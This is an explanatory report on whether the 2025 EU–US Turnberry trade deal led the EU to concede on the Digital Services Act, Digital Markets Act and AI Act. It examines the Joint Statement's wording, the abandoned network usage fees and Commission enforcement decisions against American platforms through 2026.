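# Did the 2025 EU–US trade deal trade away EU digital and AI rules?

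## What was agreed in 2025, and who said that digital rules were part of the price?

The Turnberry deal is a political agreement on trade between the European Union and the United States. US President Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), reached it at Turnberry in Scotland on 27 July 2025. It caps US tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and in exchange the EU said it would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. A 19-point Joint Statement followed on 21 August. Neither is legally binding.

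Politicians, campaigners and lobbyists on both sides of the Atlantic have argued since June 2025 about whether the EU also made concessions on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act. The Commission denies that it did.

### The three laws

The DSA requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content, explain their decisions and let users appeal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce broader risks from their services, such as election manipulation and harm to children. The Commission supervises these very large platforms, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*.

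The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals'. It must also let users delete pre-installed apps and let app developers point customers to offers elsewhere. The Commission enforces the DMA and can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. In April 2025, three months before the deal, it issued its first fines under the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

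The AI Act regulates AI systems by level of risk. It bans some practices, places duties on riskier systems and has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The heaviest fines, for banned practices, go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act*. For makers of general-purpose models the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and only the Commission can impose it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. National authorities share enforcement of the rest of the act. The Commission could not yet fine model makers at the time of the deal, because that power dates from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

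### Why Washington calls them trade barriers

A non-tariff barrier is any rule or practice, other than a customs duty, that makes trade harder. The US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade for the US government, listed the DSA and the DMA as unfair barriers in a 2025 report on foreign trade practices. The complaint is mainly that the rules fall mostly on American companies. Five of the seven gatekeepers that the Commission had designated by 2025 are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US technology policy group, counted 14 American services among the 24 that fall under the DSA's strictest rules. Meta has described the EU's approach as a "multi-billion-dollar tariff". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which lobbies for technology firms, estimates that digital barriers in Europe cost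 US companies up to nearly $100 billion a year.

US officials, lawmakers and executives had also objected to the content of the laws, arguing for months that the DSA amounts to censorship and that the AI Act stifles innovation, according to *Vague trade deal allows new US attacks on EU tech rules* (Haeck, Pollet and colleagues, Politico, 2025).

The gatekeeper test is based on a company's size and market position. It falls mostly on American companies because the largest companies in these markets are mostly American, though the Chinese firm ByteDance and the Dutch firm Booking also met it. Both sides can accept these facts, but Washington calls the result discrimination, while Brussels says it is regulating its own market.

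### The route to the deal

On 2 April 2025 Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit, which he blamed partly on other countries' tariff and non-tariff barriers. A 90-day pause on his "reciprocal" tariffs was due to end on 9 July, and that month he threatened the EU with a 30% tariff from 1 August. The EU had counter-tariffs on up to €93 billion of American exports ready to take effect on 7 August, according to *U.S.-EU Trade Framework* (Venkataraman, Stannard, McNulty and colleagues, 2026).

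The handshake deal at Turnberry averted both. The 15% tariff ceiling extends to cars, medicines and semiconductors, though European steel and aluminium still face 50%. The EU announced $750 billion of American energy purchases and $600 billion of investment in the United States, but both depend largely on private companies, which the Commission cannot command. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

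The Joint Statement took more than three weeks to appear, partly because of digital rules. Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025), relaying the Financial Times on 17 August, reported that the two sides disagreed over the wording and that the US wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the DSA. The published text, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), names none of the three laws but commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers".

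### June and July: the reports and the denials

The claim that digital rules were part of the bargain is older than the deal. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Trade Representative's office had circulated a draft "agreement on reciprocal trade". According to the business site Verdict, under the draft the two sides would open a dialogue on the DMA and work to exempt American companies. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that the exemption would last until the dialogue produced a result, and that the American demands also included objections to the DSA and the AI Act. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, so even a temporary exemption would have left only two subject to the DMA. The draft was an American proposal, so it is evidence of what Washington wanted but not that Brussels accepted any of it.

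The German newspaper Handelsblatt went further in the last week of June, reporting that officials in Brussels were working on a committee in which they would consult their American counterparts on how to apply the digital rules to US companies. European start-ups took the reports seriously. In the Startup-Verband's open letter of 25 June, *Negotiations With the USA* (2025), their representatives urged von der Leyen not to let anyone weaken or delay enforcement of the DMA, and to avoid "dialogue formats" plainly meant to stall. They worried that the EU would pause enforcement without changing the text of the law. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned digital services tax, a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and accused Canada of copying the EU. Canada dropped the tax, which set off more speculation about what Brussels might do.

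The Commission's denials came quickly but differed in scope. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, told Bloomberg TV "Of course not" when asked whether changes to the DMA were part of the tariff talks. On 30 June, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "The legislations will not be changed." Foo and Meijer, in *EU tech rules not included in U.S. trade talks, EU Commission says*, reported for Reuters that Regnier also described the DMA and the DSA as "not on the table". Those words rule out an amendment but are less clear about enforcement, which was the start-ups' concern. Stieffatre's *European Commission continues to deny any relaxation of DMA and DSA* records a broader assurance from the Commission's spokesperson that same day that the EU would not adjust how it implements its laws to suit other countries' requests.

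Ribera was more open to a dialogue. She told Handelsblatt that she favoured talking to companies and to "the political forces involved" if regulation caused problems, but would not let other countries tell the EU what laws to have. In an interview for The Capitol Forum's *EU Competition Chief says Bloc 'Won't Compromise Sovereignty' in Talks with U.S.* (2025), she denied reports of a joint committee less firmly than she denied those about the law itself, answering "Not to the extent I know" when asked if they were true and adding that a committee was not part of any discussion.

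Regnier's statement did not mention the AI Act, but in early July Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Politico that the DSA, the DMA and the AI rules were all "not part of the trade negotiations from our side". On 9 July the Commission told the European Parliament that the EU's legislation was non-negotiable, and it repeated that position after the deal in its *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025).

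Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also raised the issue. Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chairs the trade committee, warned against a concession. Petra Steger, of Austria's far-right Freedom Party, raised the matter with the Commission in a written question (P-002815/2025) and a follow-up (E-003643/2025). Virkkunen answered for the Commission.

Shortly before the deal, Zach Meyers argued in the Centre for European Reform's *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* that the EU could satisfy Trump with superficial concessions. It could agree to a dialogue on the DMA and present its decision to drop an EU-wide digital tax as a favour, although the tax had little chance of passing anyway. It could also point to its new code of practice for AI developers, which was milder than earlier drafts, largely for European reasons. Meyers advised against anything more serious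 because he saw little evidence that concessions would secure a lasting deal.

### After the handshake: who said what

Von der Leyen said on 27 July that EU digital regulation was not part of the agreement. The next day a senior EU official told Politico that there was "absolutely no commitment on digital regulation, nor on digital taxes". Hours later the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2025), which already contained the phrase about unjustified digital trade barriers. It also said that the EU would not adopt network usage fees, which large online services would pay to telecom operators for carrying their traffic. The Commission's trade spokesperson, Olof Gill, confirmed the point about fees but insisted that it did not affect the EU's right to regulate. The Commission had already shelved the idea, so it gave up little, but this was still a commitment on digital policy that the senior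 official had not mentioned.

The Americans who welcomed the deal mostly described it as an opening for further talks on digital rules. CCIA called it a "process to remove unjustified barriers to digital trade". The White House's *Landmark U.S.-EU Trade Deal Is Another Big Win for Americans* (2025), a collection of praise for the deal, includes a statement by the Software & Information Industry Association, which hoped to continue its conversations about the DMA in the following weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 29 July that Europe's "attack on our tech companies" was "going to be on the table". Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, said the DSA might come up in the continuing talks.

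Members of Congress made a stronger claim. In a letter of 30 July, Darin LaHood and 20 colleagues asked Trump to "hold the EU to its commitment", which they wanted the EU to honour by "eliminating discriminatory features of laws like the Digital Markets Act" (Office of Rep. LaHood, 2025). But they also asked for "comprehensive commitments" on existing laws, an odd request if the EU had already given them. In early August the State Department told its diplomats to press for a narrower definition of illegal content in the DSA and for lower fines. The US was still asking for changes after the handshake, which is good evidence that it had not obtained them at Turnberry.

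In December, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, went further than the July statements. Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) quotes him as saying that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors". The 19 points contain no such language.

European critics feared what the same vague wording might lead to. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that the deal sent "the wrong signal" and that giving way would invite Trump to attack EU laws next, as Haeck and colleagues reported. Max Bank of LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, warned of a "creeping erosion of our laws" if the American reading of the deal proved right, according to heise online's *EU-US customs deal*. By September some campaigners said that the damage had begun. The *NGO Letter to von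 der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty*, published by AlgorithmWatch, accused the EU of "delaying urgent antitrust and digital enforcement" in its search for compromise with Washington.

Other analysts saw no digital concession in the deal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Why the DSA is not up for negotiation* said the Commission's concessions were "confined to the trade sphere", though it too warned against softening the DSA to win goodwill. CEPA's *Did Tech Win in the Trade Deal* concluded that American companies would still have to follow European rules in Europe.

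### Four versions of the claim

People who say that the EU "traded away" its digital rules can mean quite different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. The deal changed the laws. Hardly anyone has said this outright, and a political statement cannot do it: the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to pass any amendment. To support this version, someone would have to point to a changed article, or at least to an undertaking to change one.

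2. The deal contained a promise of softer enforcement. This was the fear of the start-ups in June, and Greer's remark in December comes close to asserting it. The Commission could make such a promise without a vote in Parliament, because it enforces the DMA and supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. The promise could be in the text or in a private assurance.

3. The deal gave Washington wording to invoke later. Haeck and colleagues suggested this within days, and Venkataraman and colleagues warned that the lack of a binding text left room for conflicting readings. This version can be true even if the Commission intended no concession at all. What matters is whether US officials have used the phrase, and to what effect.

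4. The EU softened its rules afterwards to protect the deal. The campaigners' letter of September makes this accusation. Delays, small fines and amended laws would all count as evidence, but only together with some sign of the motive, since the EU had reasons of its own to simplify its rules. Meyers's advice shows how hard the motive is to establish: a government can present a reform that it wanted anyway as a gift to Trump, and it can just as easily present a concession to Trump as a reform.

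## What does the Joint Statement say about digital rules, and how did each side read it?

Only one of the 19 points, the four-sentence point 17, deals directly with digital trade barriers. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) and the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) match apart from details of spelling, but the EU and the US disagree about what the words mean.

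### Point 17, clause by clause

In the first sentence of point 17, the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". They define neither "unjustified" nor "digital trade barriers", and "address" could mean anything from discussing a rule to repealing it. They use stronger language in point 8, where they commit to work together to "reduce or eliminate" non-tariff barriers in general. The commitment in point 17 applies to both sides, but the only example that follows is European.

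That example is in the second sentence, where the EU confirms "in that respect" that it will not "adopt or maintain network usage fees". "In that respect" could mean that these fees are the only barrier the negotiators had in mind, in which case the EU met its commitment by giving them up, or that the fees are only the first example and other barriers could also be covered. heise online noticed the ambiguity in July, when the same words appeared in the White House fact sheet, and warned that the US could interpret them much more broadly.

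The rest of point 17 concerns customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. Neither side will impose them, and both intend to support the World Trade Organization's moratorium on such duties and seek a permanent ban. This was already EU policy. The commitment does not directly affect digital services taxes, which are charged on revenue rather than imports.

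Point 17 does not mention those taxes, and none of the 19 points names the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. ACT | The App Association (2025), an American industry group, complained on the day of publication that the text included no action on the DMA or the AI Act. The group wanted the EU to loosen both laws, so its complaint is good evidence that the text contains no concession on either.

A few other points touch on digital matters. The general pledge in point 8 comes with examples about cars, product testing and technical standards "in key sectors of mutual interest". In *Fragile truce*, Markeviciute hoped these sectors might include telecommunications, space and digital technology. The US already lists the DSA and the DMA as trade barriers, so its officials could also cite point 8 against these laws, although the examples offer little support for doing so.

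Under point 13, American testing bodies can certify radio equipment for the EU market, including for cybersecurity. The two sides will also negotiate an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity assessments. Markeviciute called the certification provision "a clear win for the US". It affects who may test a product, but the EU still sets the requirements. Point 5 covers AI chips and technology security.

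In point 18, the EU says it intends to consult the US and American traders on customs reform and digitalising trade procedures. The published text contains neither the DMA dialogue nor the temporary exemption that the American draft of June reportedly contained.

### The laws that the negotiators did name

Points 10 to 12 are much more specific about EU environmental and corporate law.

| Point | EU law | What the EU undertook to do |
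|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deforestation Regulation, which restricts imports linked to deforestation | Work to address the concerns of US producers and avoid "undue impact" on trade |
| 11 | Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on carbon-intensive imports | Work to provide "additional flexibilities" in implementation |
| 12 | Two directives on corporate due diligence and sustainability reporting | Try to prevent "undue restrictions" on trade, and propose changes to civil liability rules and climate duties |
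| 17 | None | Address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not introduce network usage fees |

This contrast supports the Commission's account. If the negotiators had agreed to change the DMA, they could have named it and the parts to be changed, as they did with other laws. Jorge Liboreiro of Euronews drew the comparison on the day the text came out. According to MNI's *US-EU*, which relayed his report, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič answered that "we kept these issues out of the trade negotiations".

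But the same points weaken the European Commission's broader claim, in its *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement on Transatlantic Trade*, that "our legislative framework and our regulatory autonomy are not up for negotiation". In point 12, the EU promises the US that it will propose changes to one of its own directives. Brussels Report (2025), a commentary site that favours lighter regulation, pointed out that the Commission had already proposed to simplify that directive for domestic reasons. Even so, the Q&A describes the promise as an agreement to "exchange views", which is much milder than the wording of point 12. This difference is a reason to check the Commission's assurances about digital law against the Joint Statement too.

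### How the wording changed between July and August

In the fact sheet that the White House published on 28 July, the two sides "intend to address" unjustified digital trade barriers. In the Joint Statement of 21 August, they "commit to address" them. The change is small but probably deliberate, because the August text also uses the weaker verb, as where the EU "intends" to eliminate its tariffs on American industrial goods. The sentence on network usage fees stayed the same, and the passage on the World Trade Organization was new. The German Marshall Fund's comparison of the July and August terms lists "No change" on digital trade, which is right about the substance but leaves out the firmer verb.

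The fact sheet was an American summary, so its wording may not be exactly what Trump and von der Leyen agreed. The European Commission's *EU-US trade deal explained* (2025), published on 29 July, did not mention digital barriers or network usage fees, and said that the deal "fully respects the EU's regulatory sovereignty".

A dispute over possible DSA concessions held up the Joint Statement. It centred on the language about non-tariff barriers, according to EU officials quoted in the Financial Times' *EU push to protect digital rules holds up trade statement with US*. Timing was another problem, because the Americans wanted to know when the EU would cut its tariffs and Brussels said it could not give precise dates for its internal approvals.

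The delay also kept European carmakers waiting. The Commission had expected Trump to lower the tariff on their cars from 27.5% to 15% by 15 August, but a US official told the paper that the cut would have to wait for the joint statement. The published statement said the cut would apply from the first day of the month in which the EU proposed its own tariff reductions. The Commission made its proposals in August, so the lower rate was due from 1 August. The report about digital rules relied on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not independently confirm it. Gill, the Commission's trade spokesperson, did confirm that the draft had come back to the EU for review.

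If the officials were right, the final wording looks like a compromise in which the EU kept its digital laws out of the text and the US got a general phrase it could return to later. The newspaper did not publish the competing drafts, so it is unclear who asked for the word "commit".

### Network usage fees

The promise on network usage fees is the one explicit digital concession in the Joint Statement. Deutsche Telekom, Orange and other European operators have argued for years that large online services cause much of the traffic on their networks and should pay a "fair share" of the cost of building those networks. The technology companies call this an internet tax and say customers would pay twice, first for internet access and then through higher prices for streaming and cloud services.

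The US already opposed network usage fees before Trump's second term. When the EU consulted on them in 2023, telecom operators wanted to charge companies that accounted for more than 5% of average peak traffic. The Biden administration objected that this could entrench the largest operators and raise costs for users, according to Brodkin (2025), in *Trump claims Europe won't make Big Tech pay ISPs*.

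No EU law provided for the fees in July 2025, so the EU had none of its own to "maintain". The Commission was preparing a reform of telecoms law, the Digital Networks Act, which might have included them. The EU therefore promised not to "adopt" fees that it had only considered.

The Commission's spokespeople gave conflicting answers about whether it had promised even that. On 29 July, Thomas Regnier said the American claim was not correct, according to *US wrong to claim EU will forget 'fair share' network fees* (Newman, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. He called the fair-share question "a remaining issue" that the coming law would address, and said it had nothing particularly to do with the US. Gill confirmed the American claim the same day.

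Two days later Regnier gave a new explanation, Foo reported for Reuters. He said the Commission believed a network fee was "not a viable solution", based on a White Paper of February 2024. He also said the exemption would not be only for American companies. But it is hard to see why he had described the matter as unresolved on the Tuesday if the White Paper had already settled it. Dean Bubley, a technology analyst quoted by Brodkin, speculated that the Commission had received a lot of negative feedback on the fees and that the deal gave it "a nice, Trump-shaped excuse" to drop them. If he is right, the EU gave up little by making the promise, which is the kind of concession Meyers had recommended before the deal.

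It was still a commitment to a foreign government about the content of a future EU law. On 26 August, five days after the EU confirmed it in the Joint Statement, Regnier told reporters that the Commission was still analysing responses to its consultation on the Digital Networks Act. Two days later, Table.Media's *Digital Networks Act* (2025) reported that the proposal would come late and without "fair share", and that members of the European Parliament were criticising the trade deal's effect on digital law.

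The Digital Networks Act proposal that Virkkunen presented on 21 January 2026 contains no network usage fees. Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of network fees* reported that Articles 191 to 193 set out a voluntary conciliation mechanism instead, and described the abandonment of the fees during the trade talks as "a geopolitical gesture". AFP's *EU won't ask Big Tech to pay for telecoms overhaul* (2026) also treated the proposal as confirming the promise to Washington.

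Technology companies have worried that operators could get the same payments another way. If a regulator could settle disputes over how networks connect and exchange traffic, it might order an online service to pay an operator without calling the payment a fee. Markeviciute raised this possibility in August 2025, and CCIA, the technology lobby that had welcomed the promise in July, has since complained of hidden "backdoors" in the act. A voluntary mechanism threatens them less than a compulsory one, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments could amend the proposal to make it compulsory before they pass it.

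### How Brussels and Washington read the text

The European Commission said in its Q&A that the deal meant "nothing" for the DMA and the DSA, and that changes to the two laws "were not on the table". On 21 August, Šefčovič likewise said that the pledge on non-tariff barriers did not mean that the EU would amend its digital legislation (Newman, 2025, *Global online platforms will avoid 'fair share' network fee*).

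Šefčovič was less definite about the future. Brussels Report quotes him asking, "Will it come later, will it be discussed?" and then saying that a relationship so vast would surely bring many issues up for discussion. He did not offer to negotiate, but he did not rule out talks either. His remarks fit the opening of the Joint Statement, where the two sides call their framework "a first step in a process" that they can extend to "additional areas".

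The American reading was already public by then. Before the Joint Statement came out, a US official told the Financial Times that "the EU agreed to address these barriers when our initial agreement was struck". The remark was therefore about the July handshake agreement, but it is very close to the text of point 17. In their letter, LaHood and other members of Congress went further and treated the EU's commitment as one to eliminate parts of the DMA.

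The official's claim fits the text, as the EU did agree to address digital trade barriers. The letter's version doesn't fit, because the EU did not accept in the 19 points that the DMA is an unjustified barrier, or that addressing a barrier means removing it.

The Commission's answer, "Nothing", also fits the text if the question is whether the deal requires changes to the DMA or the DSA. Its broader statements are harder to defend. It wrote in the Q&A that the Joint Statement "does not include any commitment on EU digital regulations", which is true only if a promise about future telecoms law does not count. The Q&A does not mention network usage fees, even in its answer about digital trade.

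Reporters pressed the Commission on these points on 26 August, hours after Trump threatened new tariffs over digital taxes and rules. In the transcript of the European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 26/08/2025* (2025), a spokesperson maintained that digital regulation was not part of the agreement. When a reporter asked whether the Commission would clarify what counts as an unjustified digital trade barrier, the spokesperson declined to discuss it.

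Both sides can claim support from point 17 because they disagree about what is "unjustified". The Commission argues that its laws apply to every company regardless of nationality, and Regnier noted at the briefing that its last three enforcement decisions under the DSA concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok. On that view, the DSA is not an unjustified barrier, so the EU has no duty to address it. Washington regards both the DSA and the DMA as unfair barriers, so in its view point 17 covers both. The Joint Statement does not define "unjustified", set a deadline or name an arbiter to settle the dispute.

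Keeping the laws out of the text also had a disadvantage for the EU. The Commission says the Joint Statement respects the EU's regulatory autonomy, but no clause in it recognises that autonomy or rules out retaliation against EU digital laws. Another reporter at the briefing noted that the EU had secured a tariff ceiling for medicines as insurance against future American measures, and asked whether it should have sought similar protection for its regulations. The spokesperson replied that the agreement covered the subjects Trump had already put forward "very concretely".

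### Legal force

The European Commission describes the Joint Statement as "a political text and not legally binding". The two sides said in its last paragraph that they would "promptly document" an agreement to implement it. The EU's tariff cuts needed legislation, and the Commission proposed two regulations in August 2025.

The European Parliament approved the main one on 16 June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, according to its *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EU Lawmakers Approve US Trade Deal Ahead of Trump Deadline* (2026) reported that the member states' governments were due to give final approval on 26 June.

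The main regulation removes tariffs on American industrial goods and gives some American seafood and farm products easier access to the EU market. The second extends tariff-free imports of lobster. According to the European Parliament (2026), Parliament and the governments added several safeguards for European producers. The main regulation will expire at the end of 2029 unless they renew it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) also describes the two regulations as implementing the tariff-related parts of the deal. The Next Web reported that the legislation does not cover "the larger tech question".

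Point 17 therefore remains a political promise, and the US cannot take the EU to court for breaking it. But the American promise to cap tariffs at 15% is also only political. If Washington decides that the EU has failed to address a digital trade barrier, it can threaten to raise tariffs again, and the Joint Statement gives the EU no legal way to stop it.

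## Has the EU eased enforcement of the DSA and DMA since the deal?

On 25 August 2025, four days after the Joint Statement came out, Trump told all countries with digital taxes or digital rules to remove them or face higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. He wrote that such measures "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology", in a post quoted in the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Administration Should Do the Same for Digital Protectionism* (2026). He did not name the EU, which had just announced plans to buy American AI chips. The Commission replied that its digital rules were "not part of our agreement".

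Despite that reply, the Commission could still soften enforcement without any change in the law, as European start-ups had feared in June 2025.

### The main decisions against American platforms

| Date | Company | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, before the deal | Apple | DMA | €500 million fine |
| April 2025, before the deal | Meta | DMA | €200 million fine |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95 billion fine, after a reported delay of several days |
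| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million fine, after a reported delay of months |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million fine |
| November 2026 | Meta | DSA | No fine, after Meta pledged to make illegal content easier to report |

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google for favouring its own services in online advertising. The fine came under ordinary competition law, so it is not direct evidence about the DSA or the DMA. But it is the clearest reported case of trade policy affecting a decision against an American platform. Reuters reported that the Commission had planned to announce the fine on 1 September and delayed it after Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected. At the time, Washington had not yet cut its tariff on European cars.

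The delay lasted only a few days, and the fine was still $3.5 billion. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation, according to *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025). Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to foreign practices found unfair to US commerce.

X waited much longer for a decision. The Commission sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024, and a year later the Financial Times reported that the Commission was delaying its decision while trade talks continued. It fined X in December 2025, more than four months after the EU and US reached the deal at Turnberry. By June 2026, the Commission had imposed DSA penalties on two large platforms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

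The July 2026 fine on Google covered two breaches of the DMA. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) reports that €460 million was for giving Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence in Search than its rivals'. The other €430 million was for restricting developers on Google Play, its app store, from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and for charging what the Commission considered excessive fees on outside purchases.

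The €890 million fine was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's yearly turnover and less than 3% of the maximum under the DMA, which is 10% of turnover. These percentages are based on Lawfare's estimate that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion and a maximum fine above €30 billion.

But the April 2025 fines were also far below the ceiling. Apple's is the best comparison with Google's because both were for stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers. The Commission fined Apple €500 million before the deal and Google €430 million after it. Two fines on different companies can't prove that the Commission's standards stayed the same, but they give little reason to think the deal lowered them.

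April 2025 is not a perfect baseline either. The White House had already announced in February that it would scrutinise the DMA and the DSA, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The Commission may have been cautious before the trade talks began, in which case its caution was a response to American pressure but not a concession it made at Turnberry.

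### Evidence of a softer approach

The most direct evidence comes from unnamed officials. In late November 2025, Thomas reported for the news service MNI (*EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words-Officials*) that the Commission was likely to continue its "strategy of trying to calm U.S. concerns" over both laws, despite calls for a tougher line from Ribera, the competition chief. About a week later, the Commission fined X. The officials may still have been right, since the Commission could try to calm Washington by making fines smaller or later without ending them.

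In April 2026, Euronews (2026) also reported that the EU had in recent months been stressing areas where it could cooperate with Washington instead of fines on technology companies. Šefčovič named online safety and fair competition as common tasks. The friendlier language did not stop the Commission from fining Google €890 million less than three months later.

European officials also acknowledged in December 2025 that they had begun to delay or loosen upcoming regulations, according to Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). But they defended the X fine and new competition investigations into Alphabet and Meta as simply applying the rules already in force. The investigations concern how the two companies use their own AI in their platforms.

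In November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal posts, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The EU's technology chief said people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to report a post. The decision could also look like leniency, but the Commission does not reserve such settlements for American companies. It settled part of its case against the Chinese retailer AliExpress in a similar way in June 2025.

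The Commission also continued to act against Meta. In July it issued a preliminary finding about design features that it says encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. On 3 December it issued another, that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of such advertisements, which people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta can contest both findings, and neither has yet led to a fine.

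The scam case also shows how slow DSA enforcement can be. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach the preliminary finding. Some of that time might be explained by political caution and some by the work involved, which included studying Meta's internal records and complaints from regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria.

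### Legal caution and compliance

The Commission also has ordinary legal reasons to keep fines moderate. A DSA fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so the Commission cannot impose the maximum of 6% of turnover by default. Companies can challenge fines in court, and the Commission has few earlier judgments on either law to rely on. A modest fine may therefore do more to enforce the DMA than a huge one if it is more likely to survive an appeal.

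The changes a decision requires often matter more than the fine. The Commission gave Google 60 days to treat rival services fairly in Search and to let developers promote outside offers freely. TrendForce judged that changes to search traffic and app-store fees could affect Google's long-term business more than the fine. Google said it might have to remove live hotel, flight and restaurant information that European users rely on. In Meta's case, too, a promise to redesign the reporting tool could help users sooner than a fine followed by years of litigation.

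These explanations fit the size of the fines well, but they don't rule out a political motive, because a regulator would choose moderate fines whether it was worried about losing in court or about tariffs. The reports about timing are stronger evidence of a political motive, because they link the delays directly to trade. Trade concerns probably delayed the decisions on Google's advertising business and on X. But the Commission eventually fined both companies, and there is no comparable evidence that it abandoned a case to please Washington.

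### What Washington has asked for since the deal

On 24 November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick and US Trade Representative Greer met Šefčovič. Euronews (2025) reported that Lutnick said the Europeans should reconsider how they implement their digital rules if they wanted further tariff relief. He wanted the rules applied to American companies in a "more balanced" way but did not ask for their repeal. A European official answered that steel and aluminium were separate from digital policy.

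Lutnick offered lower tariffs in exchange for softer enforcement. His offer, like the American requests of summer 2025, suggests that Washington had not obtained softer enforcement at Turnberry.

The US next threatened European companies. In December the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) named DHL, SAP, the French AI developer Mistral and several others as firms that had enjoyed free access to the American market. It noted that US law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that Greer threatened to use "every tool" unless Brussels stopped "harassing" American technology companies. The 15% tariff ceiling would not protect against such fees, because it applies to goods.

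By April 2026 the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to Greer, quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). He also told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). He had "certain Section 301 potential actions in draft" in case negotiations failed, according to *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026).

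These talks resemble the dialogue in the American draft of June 2025, but the Commission fined Google in July, so it evidently did not grant the exemption that was supposed to come with the dialogue.

Digital services taxes caused a separate dispute. France has charged a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies since 2019. In mid-June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped the tax, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). He also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new taxes of this kind (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). National governments set these taxes, so the Commission could not have traded them away on its own. During Trump's first term, the US opened Section 301 cases against several such taxes but reached settlements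 that avoided tariffs, according to Skadden.

### July 2026: the Google fine and the American response

On 21 July 2026, two days before the Google decision, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump that EU digital policies unfairly targeted American companies and urged him to open trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 case covering both the DMA and the DSA, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

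Greer responded to the fine on the day it was announced, accusing the Commission of "an increasingly aggressive approach" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union* (2026). He calculated that the Commission's fines on Google together amounted to more than 2% of the EU's budget. He also called two other recent DMA actions, concerning Google's Android system and its search service, "a de facto forced technology transfer". He said the US was trying to resolve its concerns through dialogue, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

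Greer presumably used "ceasefire" to mean a pause in enforcement while the talks continued, so the US was still asking for much the same thing as a year earlier.

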